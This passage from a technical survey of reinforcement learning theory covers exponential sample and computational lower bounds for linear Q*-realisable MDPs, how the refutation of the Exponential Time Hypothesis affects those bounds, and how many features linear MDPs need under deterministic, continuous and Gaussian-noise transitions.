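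Until the learner takes a*, the transitions are also the same and all rewards before the last step are zero. The learner can therefore find a* only by happening to try it, or by sampling last-step rewards until it sees a 1, which takes at least about 3 × 2^H attempts. A simulator lets the learner jump straight to the last step, but the rewards there are almost always zero.

To make this precise, the proof compares the MDP with another one that has no hidden action and no rewards. A learner that makes n calls can try at most n of the k actions, so in the second MDP there is some action that it tries with probability at most n/k. If that action is a* in the first MDP, the learner sees the same data in both unless it happens to receive a 1 at the last step. It will therefore usually fail to identify a*. The number of calls needed is at least

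min(e^{Ω(d)}, Ω(2^H)),

where Ω hides constant factors. With 10,001 features and 100 steps, the construction has about 5 × 10²¹ actions and requires more than 10²⁰ simulator calls. With ten features, the same formula allows only one action. The theorem describes how the cost grows for large d, and it does not show that every small problem is hard.

The number of actions is not the only source of difficulty. If every policy's action-values are linear, a learner with a simulator needs polynomially many samples, regardless of the number of actions. Weisz and colleagues conclude that, once H exceeds 1, the sample complexity of assuming linearity only for the optimal value function is exponentially larger than that of assuming it for every policy.

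### A gap helps with a simulator but not online

The hidden action is hard to detect partly because it is only slightly better than the others at the last step. Suppose instead that in every state the best action beats every worse action by at least some constant Δ. With a simulator, the learner can estimate the last-step values to within less than Δ/2 and so pick an optimal action in every last-step state. One step earlier, it samples a state-action pair, follows these optimal actions to the end of the episode and records the total reward. That total is an unbiased sample of Q*, so the estimation error from the last step doesn't carry over. Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang used this idea to prove a sample complexity polynomial in d, H and 1/Δ.

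An online learner cannot do the same. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) constructs problems with a gap of at least 1/24. In these problems, any online learner needs 2^{c·min(d,H)} samples, for some constant c > 0, to have more than a 10% chance of finding a policy within 0.05 of optimal.

Their example again uses nearly perpendicular unit vectors, now with dot products between −1/6 and 1/6. There are about e^{d/288} of them, each corresponding to one action and one state. There is also a terminal state, where the learner can earn nothing more. The episode starts in a random non-terminal state. In state i, action j leads to state j with probability

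p = v_i·v_j + 1/3,

which lies between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to the terminal state. The hidden action a* instead earns v_i·v_{a*} + 1/3 and goes directly to the terminal state. Action i in state i also ends there, with a reward of 1/8.

Every other action has an immediate reward of −p/3. If it leads to state j, the learner can take a* there and earn v_j·v_{a*} + 1/3. The value of action j is therefore

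−p/3 + p(v_j·v_{a*} + 1/3) = p(v_j·v_{a*}),

which is linear in the features p·v_j, with weights v_{a*}. This value is at most 1/12, whereas a* is worth at least 1/6 in every state but its own. The best alternative is the action worth 1/8, so the gap is at least 1/24. In the hidden action's own state a* is worth 1/8, and the gap is again at least 1/24.

Before the last step, no reward or transition depends on which action is a* unless the learner takes it. Last-step rewards do depend on it, but at every earlier step the learner moves to the terminal state with probability at least 1/2. In a 100-step episode, its chance of reaching the last step without taking a* is at most 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 10⁻³⁰. With a simulator, the learner can query about d last-step rewards directly and, because they are linear in the features, solve for v_{a*}.

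This result shows that online learning can require exponentially more samples than learning with a simulator, whereas the two require nearly the same number in the tabular case. Wang and colleagues modify the example to show that the gap remains even when every state can be reached with certainty by some policy. The route goes through a*, so a learner that has not yet found a* cannot use it.

### Conditions that restore sample efficiency

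Linear Q*-realisability is sufficient when transitions and rewards are both deterministic. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that a learner can then act optimally in all but at most d episodes by following the most optimistic weight vector consistent with its data. If the data already determine the value of every state-action pair along an episode's path, the optimistic prediction is correct and the episode is optimal. Otherwise, the learner can calculate the value of the last undetermined pair from the rewards it receives, because all later values on the path are exact. This gives a linear equation for θ* that is independent of the earlier ones, and there can be at most d such equations.

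In the hidden-action tree of Weisz and colleagues, only the rewards at the last step are random. That randomness is enough to raise the bound from d episodes to exponentially many.

Other exceptions combine linear Q* with a gap. Wang and colleagues note that polynomially many samples suffice online if the transitions are nearly deterministic. They also prove two results for random transitions, under conditions that prevent a policy's losses from being concentrated in very rare states. One condition requires, at every step and for every policy π,

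E[(V* − V^π)²] ≤ C × (E[V* − V^π])²,

where the average is over the states that π visits at that step. If a policy loses a fixed amount in states that it reaches with probability p, and nothing elsewhere, C must be at least 1/p. In the online example with 100 steps, some policies would need a C of at least 2⁹⁹.

The other condition, hypercontractivity, requires the average fourth power of any linear function of the features to be at most a constant times the square of its average second power. Gaussian features and features spread uniformly over the corners of a hypercube satisfy this, but the condition must hold for the distribution of features under every policy. Under either condition, the number of episodes needed is polynomial and does not depend on the number of actions.

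If there is a gap, the learner can also succeed without a full simulator. In 2021, Li, Chen and colleagues proved that polynomially many samples suffice if the learner plays ordinary episodes but can occasionally go back to a state it has already visited. A robot that can return to a saved position offers this kind of access, as does a game that lets the player reload.

A learner with a full simulator does not need the gap if its features are suitable. Shariff and Szepesvári considered problems in which every feature vector is a weighted average of a polynomial number of core vectors. The learner can then predict each value by taking the same weighted average of its estimates at the core vectors, so the prediction's error is at most the largest error among those estimates. Errors therefore do not multiply as they do when the learner extrapolates.

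A different approach is to assume that V* is linear too, so that V*(s) = ⟨ψ(s), θ*⟩ for known state features ψ(s) and the same weights θ*. Since V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a), a candidate weight vector w can be correct only if

max_a ⟨φ(s,a), w⟩ = ⟨ψ(s), w⟩ in every state s.

A learner that knows the features of all states can discard every candidate that violates this condition before collecting any data. For the remaining candidates, the maximum in the Bellman backup is a linear function. The average difference between a candidate's predictions and their Bellman backups is then (w − θ*)·(the average of φ(s,a) − ψ(s′)). The prediction error in a linear bandit has the same form, so the learner can again test many candidates on one batch of data.

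*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) describes two sample-efficient algorithms for linear Q* and V*. One requires the features of the whole state-action space in advance. The other, TensorPlan, does not, but it is efficient only when there are few actions, because its sample complexity is exponential in their number. If the learner sees features only for the states it samples, and the number of actions is polynomial in d, exponential lower bounds on samples apply again. These later bounds show that the problem can be hard without the exponentially many actions that the hidden-action tree and the online example needed.

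### Enough data but too much computation

Even when few samples are enough, computing a good policy may take too long. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) studied MDPs with linear Q* and V*, deterministic transitions, random rewards and only two actions. Polynomially many samples suffice, but unless NP = RP, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a policy within 1/4 of the optimal value. This hardness also depends on the random rewards, since with deterministic rewards the algorithm of Wen and Van Roy takes time of order dH.

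The proof shows that a fast reinforcement learning algorithm would also solve 3-SAT quickly. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies every clause. Kane and colleagues use formulas that have either one solution or none. Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1985 that, even with this restriction, no randomised algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time unless NP = RP.

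Each state of the MDP represents an assignment. The environment shows the learner a clause that the assignment violates, and each of three actions flips one of the variables in that clause. If the formula has a solution w*, then w* satisfies the clause and must differ from the current assignment on at least one of its variables, so at least one action moves the learner closer to w*. Reaching w* earns a large reward. A learner that runs out of time has only a tiny chance of any reward, so a polynomial-time algorithm will almost always receive zero reward in that case. Splitting each three-way choice into two binary choices reduces the number of actions to two.

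To decide whether the formula has a solution, we run the reinforcement learning algorithm on this MDP. We can calculate the transitions and features from the formula alone. The rewards at the end of unsuccessful episodes depend on the unknown w*, so we replace them with zero. The algorithm would almost always have received zero there, so it still finds a good policy with high probability. A good policy must lead to w*, and we can easily check whether the resulting assignment satisfies the formula. If the formula has no solution, no policy can pass this check.

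For the reduction to work, Q* and V* must be linear in features that do not depend on w*. Let w and w* be lists of +1 and −1, one entry for each of n variables. The number of variables on which they differ is (n − w·w*)/2, which is linear in w*. Powers of this distance are also linear once the features include enough products. For n = 2, for example, the squared distance is

1.5 − w₁w*₁ − w₂w*₂ + 0.5 w₁w₂w*₁w*₂.

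This is the dot product of the features (1.5, −w₁, −w₂, 0.5w₁w₂), which depend only on the state, and the unknown weights (1, w*₁, w*₂, w*₁w*₂). The rewards in the construction make the optimal value a low-degree polynomial in w*, so a polynomial number of features is enough.

### How much computation

The theorem based on NP and RP rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but not algorithms that are only slightly slower. To obtain a stronger bound, Kane et al. (2023) relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in time 2^{cn}. The randomised version, rETH, extends this to randomised algorithms.

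The earlier reduction could not give an exponential bound because a learner that played the MDP quasi-polynomially many times (slightly more than any polynomial number) could learn about w* from the rewards at the end of unsuccessful episodes. Making these rewards shrink exponentially with the distance to w* would hide this information, but an exponential function is not a low-degree polynomial, so the values would no longer be linear in a small number of features.

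The 2023 construction solves this by dividing each episode into rounds. Each variable comes up once per round, and the learner must make a certain number of flips before it can decline any. The expected final reward is a product of one factor per round, each a low-degree polynomial that decreases with the number of flips. An optimal policy corrects all errors by the end of the following round, so its value contains only two factors that depend on w*. The state already records the flips from earlier rounds. The optimal values are therefore linear in about n⁴ features.

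A learner that fails to find a near-solution must keep flipping variables. Each of the roughly n³ rounds multiplies the reward by at most 1 − c/n² for some constant c, so the expected reward ends up exponentially small in n. To force enough flips in every round, the reduction starts from a version of 3-SAT in which each variable appears in a bounded number of clauses and every assignment to an unsatisfiable formula leaves at least a fixed fraction of the clauses unsatisfied.

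Both d and H are about n⁴ in this construction, so exponential time in n becomes exponential time in min(d,H)^{1/4}. Under rETH, with three actions and up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, the running time must be at least about

exp(min(d,H)^{1/4}).

The best upper bound, again up to logarithmic factors, is exp(min(d,√H)) for a constant number of actions. The d term comes from searching a fine grid of weight vectors and testing the policy each one implies. The √H term comes from dividing the episode into √H blocks and trying every action sequence within a block. This second method passes value estimates between blocks using at most d independent feature vectors, so errors multiply only √H times.

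Karimi and Tan (2025) prove related hardness results in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*. They assume that every policy in a given set has linear action-values, and ask the learner to do nearly as well as the best policy in that set. One set they study contains every policy that picks the action with the highest score, where scores are linear in a second known feature map. Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best one in this set is NP-hard, even with a simulator. The other set contains softmax policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities that increase with the score. For this set, they prove that the running time must be exponential in roughly d^{1/3}, assuming the randomized exponential time hypothesis (rETH).

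### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI-found algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time for 3-SAT as

2^{O(n log log n / √(log n))}.

The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, which contradicts ETH. It also contradicts rETH, because a deterministic algorithm is a randomised one that ignores its random bits. The reductions to reinforcement learning are still correct, but the bounds that assume rETH now have a false premise.

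| Result | What it rules out | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisz and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Polynomially many samples for linear Q* | None | Stands |
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | Polynomial time for linear Q* and V* | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | Quasi-polynomial time d^{O(log d / log log d)} for linear Q* and V* | rETH | Lost its support |
| Kane and colleagues, 2023 | Time below about exp(min(d,H)^{1/4}) for linear Q* and V* | rETH | Lost its support |
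| Karimi and Tan, highest-score policies | Polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Karimi and Tan, softmax policies | Time below about exp(d^{1/3}) | rETH | Lost its support |

The refutation does not provide a faster reinforcement learning algorithm, because the reductions turn a fast learner into a fast 3-SAT solver but not the reverse. The new 3-SAT algorithms are also not usable in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier ones on formulas that have as many clauses as variables. Even with several improvements, the proved running-time bound for Anthropic's algorithm becomes better than theirs only at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses.

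An older conjecture may restore most of the strength of the exponential bounds. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^{n^{1−ε}} for any constant ε > 0. It therefore allows an exponent of n/log n, but not n^{0.99}. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent is smaller than n by a factor of only about √(log n). Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds based on ETH survive under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. Their results also cover randomised algorithms and versions of 3-SAT in which unsatisfiable formulas leave a fixed fraction of clauses unsatisfied, which is the property that the 2023 reduction needs.

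Brunner and colleagues do not discuss reinforcement learning, so applying their results to it is an inference. Suppose an algorithm for linear Q* and V* ran in time exp(min(d,H)^{1/4−ε}) for some constant ε > 0. Since d and H are both about n⁴ in the reduction, it would solve the corresponding 3-SAT problem in time of about exp(n^{1−4ε}), which the randomised form of the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. The bound of Kane and colleagues would therefore still hold with any exponent below 1/4, but it would depend on a different unproved conjecture. A variant of their construction uses more features, a quasi-polynomial number in H. For that variant, the same reasoning rules out time exp(H^{1/2−ε}), which nearly matches the exp(√H) upper bound.

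## Why exact linear transitions need very many features

None of these hardness results applies to a linear MDP, but the guarantee for LSVI-UCB is polynomial in the number of features, d, so it is useful only if d is small. Lee and Oh (2024) proved in *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework* that d must grow with the number of states when each action leads to only a small part of the state space. The regret bounds for linear MDPs remain correct in that case, but they depend on the number of states through d.

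### At least S/U features

For each state-action pair, count the next states that have positive probability, and let U be the largest of these counts. Assume that every state can follow at least one state-action pair, since we can drop any state that cannot. Then

d ≥ S/U.

The transition matrix of a linear MDP has one row per state-action pair and rank at most d, so we can show that d is at least S/U by finding S/U linearly independent rows.

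Each row gives positive probability to at most U states, which we say it covers. We can pick rows one at a time, starting with any row and then always choosing one that covers a state not yet covered, until all S states are covered. This takes at least S/U rows.

Each row in this list has a positive entry in some column where all earlier rows are zero. In any weighted sum of the rows whose weights are not all zero, the last row with a non-zero weight has such a column, and no other row contributes to the sum there. The sum is therefore not zero, so the rows are linearly independent.

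Lee and Oh illustrate the theorem with nine states, one action and U = 3. The table applies the procedure to their matrix.

| Row (current state) | Possible next states | Newly covered |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | s₁, s₂, s₃ | s₁, s₂, s₃ |
| s₇ | s₆, s₈ | s₆, s₈ |
| s₈ | s₄, s₅, s₆ | s₄, s₅ |
| s₄ | s₄, s₆, s₇ | s₇ |
| s₅ | s₉ | s₉ |

The theorem guarantees three independent rows, and the procedure finds five. The matrix has rank eight, so this environment needs eight features. S/U is only a lower bound, and the number of features needed can be much larger.

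### A grid, twenty switches and the game of Go

Suppose a learner moves on a 100 by 100 grid with five actions: the four moves and staying put. The floor is slippery, so the learner makes the intended move with probability 0.6 and each of the other four with probability 0.1. The grid has 10,000 states, and at most five of them can follow any given state, so U = 5 and d is at least 10,000/5 = 2,000.

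Suppose each episode lasts H = 100 steps. A regret bound is informative only once it falls below T, the most that any learner can lose in T steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for LSVI-UCB, √(d³H³T), falls below T after d³H³ = 8 × 10¹⁵ steps. The bound for the best tabular algorithm, √(H²SAT), does so after H²SA = 5 × 10⁸ steps. Even the minimax rate for linear MDPs, Hd√T, falls below T only after H²d² = 4 × 10¹⁰ steps. On this grid, the tabular algorithm therefore has the better guarantee, even though it ignores the features.

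The comparison favors the linear MDP, because the grid actually needs 10,000 features. For any cell, doubling the row for one action and subtracting a fifth of the sum of all five rows gives 1 for the intended cell and 0 for every other cell. Combinations of rows can therefore isolate each of the 10,000 cells, so the matrix has full rank and d³H³ becomes 10¹⁸.

In the system of twenty on/off switches, if each step changes at most one switch, U is 21 and d must be at least about 50,000. The formula d³H⁴/ε² then gives about 10²² episodes, compared with 10¹³ for the tabular bound. The ten features assumed earlier could be enough only if some action could lead to at least a tenth of the roughly one million states.

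More generally, if U grows like S^c for some c below 1, then d grows at least like S^{1−c}. Lee and Oh argue that U grows this way in most real environments, because one step usually changes the state only a little. They support this with examples, including grids, first-person navigation, board games and robot control, rather than a survey of environments.

Their estimate of about 10⁴⁰⁰ states for Go, from which they conclude that d is at least about 10³⁹⁷, is too high if a state is a board position. The board has 361 points, each of which is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ positions, or about 10¹⁷², including illegal ones. After the learner's move the opponent has at most 361 replies, so S/U is at most about 5 × 10¹⁶⁹, which is still more features than any algorithm could use.

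### Simple rules can have high rank

When transitions are deterministic, U = 1 and every row of the matrix has a single 1. Distinct rows are linearly independent, so the smallest possible d for the transitions is the number of distinct next states. One feature for each possible next state achieves this. Rewards may need an extra feature.

If d is as small as possible, two state-action pairs have the same feature vector exactly when they lead to the same next state. A designer who could supply such features would therefore already know most of what there is to learn about the transitions.

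Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, give a case where this matters in practice. A recommender system chooses items repeatedly, and every block of w consecutive choices must satisfy a rule, such as a limit on repeating the same category. The state is the list of the last w − 1 choices, which the system needs to determine what is allowed next. With m items there are m^{w−1} such lists. Each can occur as a next state, and the updates are deterministic, so a linear MDP needs at least m^{w−1} features, which is a million for ten items and w = 7.

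But the list's transitions are known exactly, because the system makes the choices itself. Only the reward is unknown, and it is linear in a small number n of parameters. Hosseini and colleagues estimate those parameters and plan with the known transitions. Their method's regret is about n√T + nD + w, where D is the largest number of steps needed to move between any two permitted lists. For many common rules, D is proportional to w. This saves data but not computation, since exact planning still takes time of order Tm^w when there are finitely many items.

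Lee and Oh propose a different remedy for environments with repeated parts. One of their examples is RiverSwim, in which the learner swims against a current along a chain of states. Swimming left always works. In a chain of 100 states, swimming right follows the same rule in 98 of them. It succeeds with probability 0.35, leaves the learner in place with probability 0.6 and otherwise carries it back one state. Despite this repetition, the transition matrix has full rank and d is 100, whereas S/U is about 33 with U = 3.

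Their algorithm learns such a rule once and reuses it wherever it applies. It still computes a separate value for each state, because two places with the same local dynamics can be at different distances from the reward. RiverSwim has three distinct local rules, each needing at most three features, which makes the regret bound about 110 times smaller than LSVI-UCB's. In simulations on chains of 8, 14 and 20 states, the algorithm's advantage over LSVI-UCB and other methods grew with the number of repeated blocks. However, someone must specify in advance which parts of the environment behave alike. If the grouping is only approximate, the regret bound gains a term proportional to T.

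Rank therefore measures how many different next-state distributions the features must represent, not how hard the environment is to describe or learn. "Move right" is a single rule for the whole grid, but it takes different cells to different next cells, and each new next cell adds a dimension.

### Continuous states

If there are infinitely many states but each state-action pair can lead to only finitely many of them, d is infinite, because the procedure in the proof never runs out of uncovered states. This applies to any deterministic system whose next states vary continuously, such as a simulated pendulum without noise.

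When the next state is random and can fall anywhere in some region, volumes replace counts. Lee and Oh state that if the states fill a region of p-dimensional space with volume vol(S), and the largest set of possible next states has volume vol(U), then

d > 2^p × vol(S)/vol(U) − 1.

The factor 2^p in the last step of the proof is wrong. The proof covers the state space with balls of radius ε and compares their number with a count based on balls of radius ε/2, which have 2^{−p} times the volume.

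A simple example confirms the error. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into m equal blocks, and each action leads to a uniformly random point in one of them. There are only m different next-state distributions, so m features are enough, but the stated bound would require more than 2m − 1.

We can avoid the problem by applying the original argument directly to volumes. Suppose that every region of positive volume can be reached from somewhere. Each new distribution covers at most vol(U), so the procedure finds at least vol(S)/vol(U) linearly independent distributions, and

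d ≥ vol(S)/vol(U).

The example with m blocks meets this bound exactly, but the bound grows very quickly with the number of state variables. If a robot has six joint angles and each can end up anywhere within a tenth of its range after one step, d must be at least a million.

### Gaussian noise gives infinitely many features

U counts every possible next state, however unlikely. Suppose the learner on the 100 by 100 grid jumps to a random cell once in a million steps. Every cell can now follow every action, so U = 10,000 and the theorem guarantees only d ≥ 1. But the change lowers the rank of the matrix by at most one, so the grid still needs at least 9,999 features.

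Noise that can reach every state therefore removes the S/U bound, and for some kinds of noise the transitions really are exactly linear. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends the linear MDP partly on these grounds, noting that linear models with possibly infinitely many features can represent a broad class of smooth functions. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Free Lunch from the Noise*, worked out the most important case, where

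s′ = f(s,a) + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

The function f can be any nonlinear function. With one state variable, the next state has density

P(s′ | s,a) = exp(−(s′ − f(s,a))²/2σ²) / (√(2π) σ).

Apart from the constant, this is the Gaussian kernel, a standard measure of similarity between two points. A kernel can always be written as a dot product of two feature vectors, which may be infinitely long. Cotter, Keshet and Srebro (2011), in *Explicit Approximations of the Gaussian Kernel*, derive one such pair of vectors by expanding the square. For any two numbers x and y,

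exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²) = exp(−x²/2σ²) × exp(−y²/2σ²) × exp(xy/σ²).

The first two factors each depend on only one of the numbers. The Taylor series of the third is the sum of (xy/σ²)^j / j! over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each of its terms splits into a power of x times the same power of y. If we define

φ_j(x) = exp(−x²/2σ²) (x/σ)^j / √(j!),

the kernel equals Σ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(y). Setting x = f(s,a) and y = s′ gives

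P(s′ | s,a) = Σ_j φ_j(f(s,a)) μ_j(s′), with μ_j(s′) = φ_j(s′)/(√(2π) σ).

This is the linear MDP formula with infinitely many features. The reward can be one more feature. The same approach works with several state variables, and Ren and colleagues note that it also works for other noise distributions, such as Laplace and Cauchy.

If the next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise with fixed variance, and f takes infinitely many values, no finite set of features can represent the transitions exactly. Gaussian densities with the same variance and different means are linearly independent, because far enough out the density with the largest mean dominates all the others. A regret bound polynomial in the number of features d is therefore useless here unless a finite number of features approximates the transitions closely enough.

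The features also contain f. The linear MDP assumption treats φ as known, so the learner can compute f(s,a) from φ(s,a), and f and σ together determine the transitions completely. The identity is still useful for planning, because it makes the value of every policy linear in φ. When f is unknown, the learner has to estimate it, and the amount of data it needs depends on how complicated f is, not on the number of features.

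### The number of features grows as the noise shrinks

Suppose there is one state variable and f(s,a) can take any value in an interval of length L. We approximate the next-state densities with d features and measure the error by the absolute difference between the true and approximate densities, integrated over all next states. This measure suits reinforcement learning because, for any value function between 0 and H, the error in its expected value is at most H times this error.

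A version of the S/U argument gives a lower bound on the number of features. We choose about L/(4σ) values of f, spaced 4σ apart, and centre an interval of width 4σ on each. Each density puts about 95% of its probability in its own interval. The approximate probabilities form a matrix with one row per density and one column per interval. If the error is below 0.9, each diagonal entry is larger than the rest of its row combined, and any such matrix has full rank. We therefore need at least one feature per density, or about L/(4σ) in total.

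About four times as many features are enough. Gaussian noise with variance σ² is the sum of two independent Gaussian noises, each with variance σ²/2, so the environment behaves as if it first drew an intermediate point z near f(s,a) and then drew s′ near z. This is the simplex form of a linear MDP, except that the index z is continuous. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes the Gaussian model as a special case of models with a hidden intermediate variable.

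We can restrict z to a grid of points σ apart, extended by two points at each end. This changes the density by less than 1.5%, except at very unlikely next states. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then gives a valid linear MDP with about L/σ + 5 features.

The table compares these two counts with the number of Taylor features φ_j. That number comes from the error bound of Cotter and colleagues, with the interval centred on zero and a kernel error of at most 0.01. The kernel's largest value is 1.

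| Noise σ | Minimum for any features | Grid of intermediate points | Taylor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| L/4 | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| L/10 | 3 | 15 | 70 |
| L/20 | 6 | 25 | 273 |
| L/100 | 26 | 105 | about 6,800 |

The Taylor count grows roughly as 1/σ², but the number of features needed grows only as 1/σ. For a fixed σ, greater accuracy takes few extra features. In one dimension, according to *Uniform convergence for Gaussian kernel ridge regression* (2025), the eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall faster than exponentially, so each additional well-chosen feature contributes much less than the one before. The eigenvalues fall more slowly as σ shrinks. *Spectral Landmarks* (2026) describes the same effect in numerical work, where the number of eigenvalues above a computer's rounding error is finite but grows as the kernel becomes narrower.

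A small error in the kernel can become a large error in the density, so some guarantees for kernel approximation look much better than this without ensuring accurate transitions. For a popular method that uses randomly chosen cosine functions as features, Cotter and colleagues quote a bound on the number of features that, for a fixed kernel error, grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ. But the density is the kernel divided by √(2π) σ, and the errors add up over the whole interval. With σ = L/1000, a kernel error of 0.01 everywhere becomes a total error of about 4, although two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2.

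With several state variables, the feature counts for each variable multiply. If six variables each have noise equal to 1% of their range, and f can take any value in the resulting box, a total error below one half requires at least about 26⁶, or 300 million, features.

Ren, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Nonlinear Control via Finite-dimensional Spectral Dynamic Embedding*, proved error bounds for a control algorithm that knows f and σ and uses m random features. The error in a policy's estimated value is of order g/√m, where g is a constant that depends on the noise. With the best scaling parameter, g grows about as fast as 1/σ in one dimension, so this bound requires on the order of 1/σ² features. The estimate also has a sampling error of order m³/√n for n samples. Doubling the number of features therefore requires 64 times as many samples to keep the sampling error the same.

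The truncated model is also no longer a true MDP, because some of its "probabilities" can be negative and they need not sum to 1. Ren and colleagues therefore had to replace the usual proof, which compares two valid MDPs.

### Values can need far fewer features than transitions

The S/U bound arises because the features of a linear MDP must predict the expected value of every function of the next state. This includes the functions that equal 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, so the features must predict the probability of each state separately. Learning does not usually require this. Value iteration uses only a few functions, and predicting their expected values may take far fewer features, as in the two-feature chain of Zanette and colleagues.

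A longer deterministic chain, with 10,000 positions, shows how large the difference can be. At each step the learner moves forward one position or stays, and the reward is its current position x divided by 10,000. Episodes last 100 steps and start in the first 9,900 positions, so the learner cannot move past the end. At the first step there are 9,901 distinct next states, so a linear MDP needs at least 9,901 features.

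The best policy always moves forward. If n steps remain, including the current one, adding up the rewards gives

Q*(x,a) = [ nx + (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + (n − 1) × 1{a = forward} ] / 10,000,

where 1{a = forward} is 1 for moving forward and 0 for staying. Q* is therefore linear in three features: the position, a constant and the indicator for moving forward. At position 500 with 100 steps left, for example, moving forward is worth 5.4950 and staying is worth 5.4851.

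The chain also satisfies linear Bellman completeness with these features. The one-step backup of w₁x + w₂ + w₃1{a = forward} is

x/10,000 + w₁(x + 1{a = forward}) + w₂ + max(w₃, 0),

which is again linear. This does not depend on the moves being deterministic. If moving forward succeeded only 70% of the time, the expected next position would be x + 0.7, and the backup would still be linear.

The amounts of data required differ by many orders of magnitude. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) gives the regret of Wen and Van Roy's algorithm for deterministic problems with linear Q* as order dH, when rewards total at most 1 per episode. With d = 3 features and H = 100 steps per episode, that is about 300 wasted episodes, or 30,000 steps. The tabular bound becomes informative after about 2 × 10⁸ steps, and the LSVI-UCB bound with 9,901 features after about 10¹⁸.

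The three features work because the reward is linear in the position. If the only reward were at position 5,000, Q* would jump from zero to a positive value at the first position from which the learner could reach it in time, and no linear function of these features has such a jump. Linear Q^π-realisability fails even with the original reward because, for example, a policy that moves forward only from even-numbered positions has values that depend on whether the position is odd or even.

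Lee and Oh's theorem concerns exact linearity, but allowing a small error in the next-state probabilities does not help much when transitions are deterministic. On a grid without slipping, any approximation whose total error is below 1 for every state-action pair still needs all 10,000 features, by the same argument about the diagonal of a matrix. A much larger error in the probabilities can be harmless, though. A model can divide the grid into 100 square blocks of 100 cells, use one feature per block to record where the next cell lies, and treat every cell in that block as equally likely. The total error is then 1.98, almost the largest possible. But if neighbouring cells differ in value by at most 0.01, the predicted value of the next cell is wrong by at most 0.18, because no two cells in a block are more than 18 moves apart.

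## When linearity holds only approximately

An MDP can be far from linear by one measure and close to linear by another, as in the block model of the grid. The available guarantees depend on which measure gives a small deviation from linearity.

### Errors in transitions and errors in values

Jin and colleagues call an MDP ζ-approximately linear if, at every step h, some μ_h and θ_h satisfy, for every state-action pair,

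‖P_h(· | s,a) − ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(·)⟩‖_TV ≤ ζ and |r_h(s,a) − ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩| ≤ ζ.

The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. It is at most 1 for two probability distributions, and it is 0.99 for the block model.

How well the features fit the values is usually measured by the largest error, ε. The features fit to within ε if, for every policy π and step h, some weight vector θ satisfies |Q^π_h(s,a) − ⟨φ(s,a), θ⟩| ≤ ε for all s and a. Some results require this only for the optimal values, Q*.

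A small ζ implies a small ε. The linear function with weights θ_h + ∫ V^π_{h+1} dμ_h differs from Q^π_h by at most ζ in the reward and 2Hζ in the expected next value, so ε is at most (2H + 1)ζ. But ε does not bound ζ, because ε = 0 whenever all rewards are zero, however nonlinear the transitions are.

LSVI-UCB tolerates a small ζ if its bonus grows over time. Jin and colleagues set β in episode k to about (d + ζ√(kd))H, whereas the exact case needs only dH. The extra part covers the lasting error in the regression labels, which more data do not remove. The bonuses over K episodes add up to about β × H√(dK), as in the exact case, so the extra part contributes

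ζ√(dK)H × H√(dK) = ζdH²K = ζdHT

to the regret. This term alone exceeds T, the largest possible regret, unless ζ is below 1/(dH). With 100 features and 100 steps, that is 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. A good policy requires a much smaller error. However many episodes the learner plays, the guaranteed loss of its final policy never falls below about ζdH², so coming within 1 unit of the best total reward (at most 100) requires a ζ of about 10⁻⁶. But this is only an upper bound, and LSVI-UCB may well do better than it guarantees.

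With Gaussian noise, a few hundred features can be enough to make the error this small. In the one-dimensional model from the previous section, with noise equal to 1% of the range, placing the intermediate points half a standard deviation apart instead of a full one, with a few more at each end, gives about 220 features and an error of about 10⁻⁸. Misspecification then hardly matters, although the exact part of the regret bound still becomes informative only after d³H³, or 10¹³, steps. With deterministic transitions, however, ζ stays at 1/2 or more until there are as many features as distinct next states.

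### Almost linear values can hide the reward

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that a small ε does not guarantee sample-efficient learning, even though learning requires only values. Its example is the binary tree mentioned earlier, with deterministic transitions and a reward of 1 at one unknown leaf. The learner knows the rest of the tree and can jump to any state.

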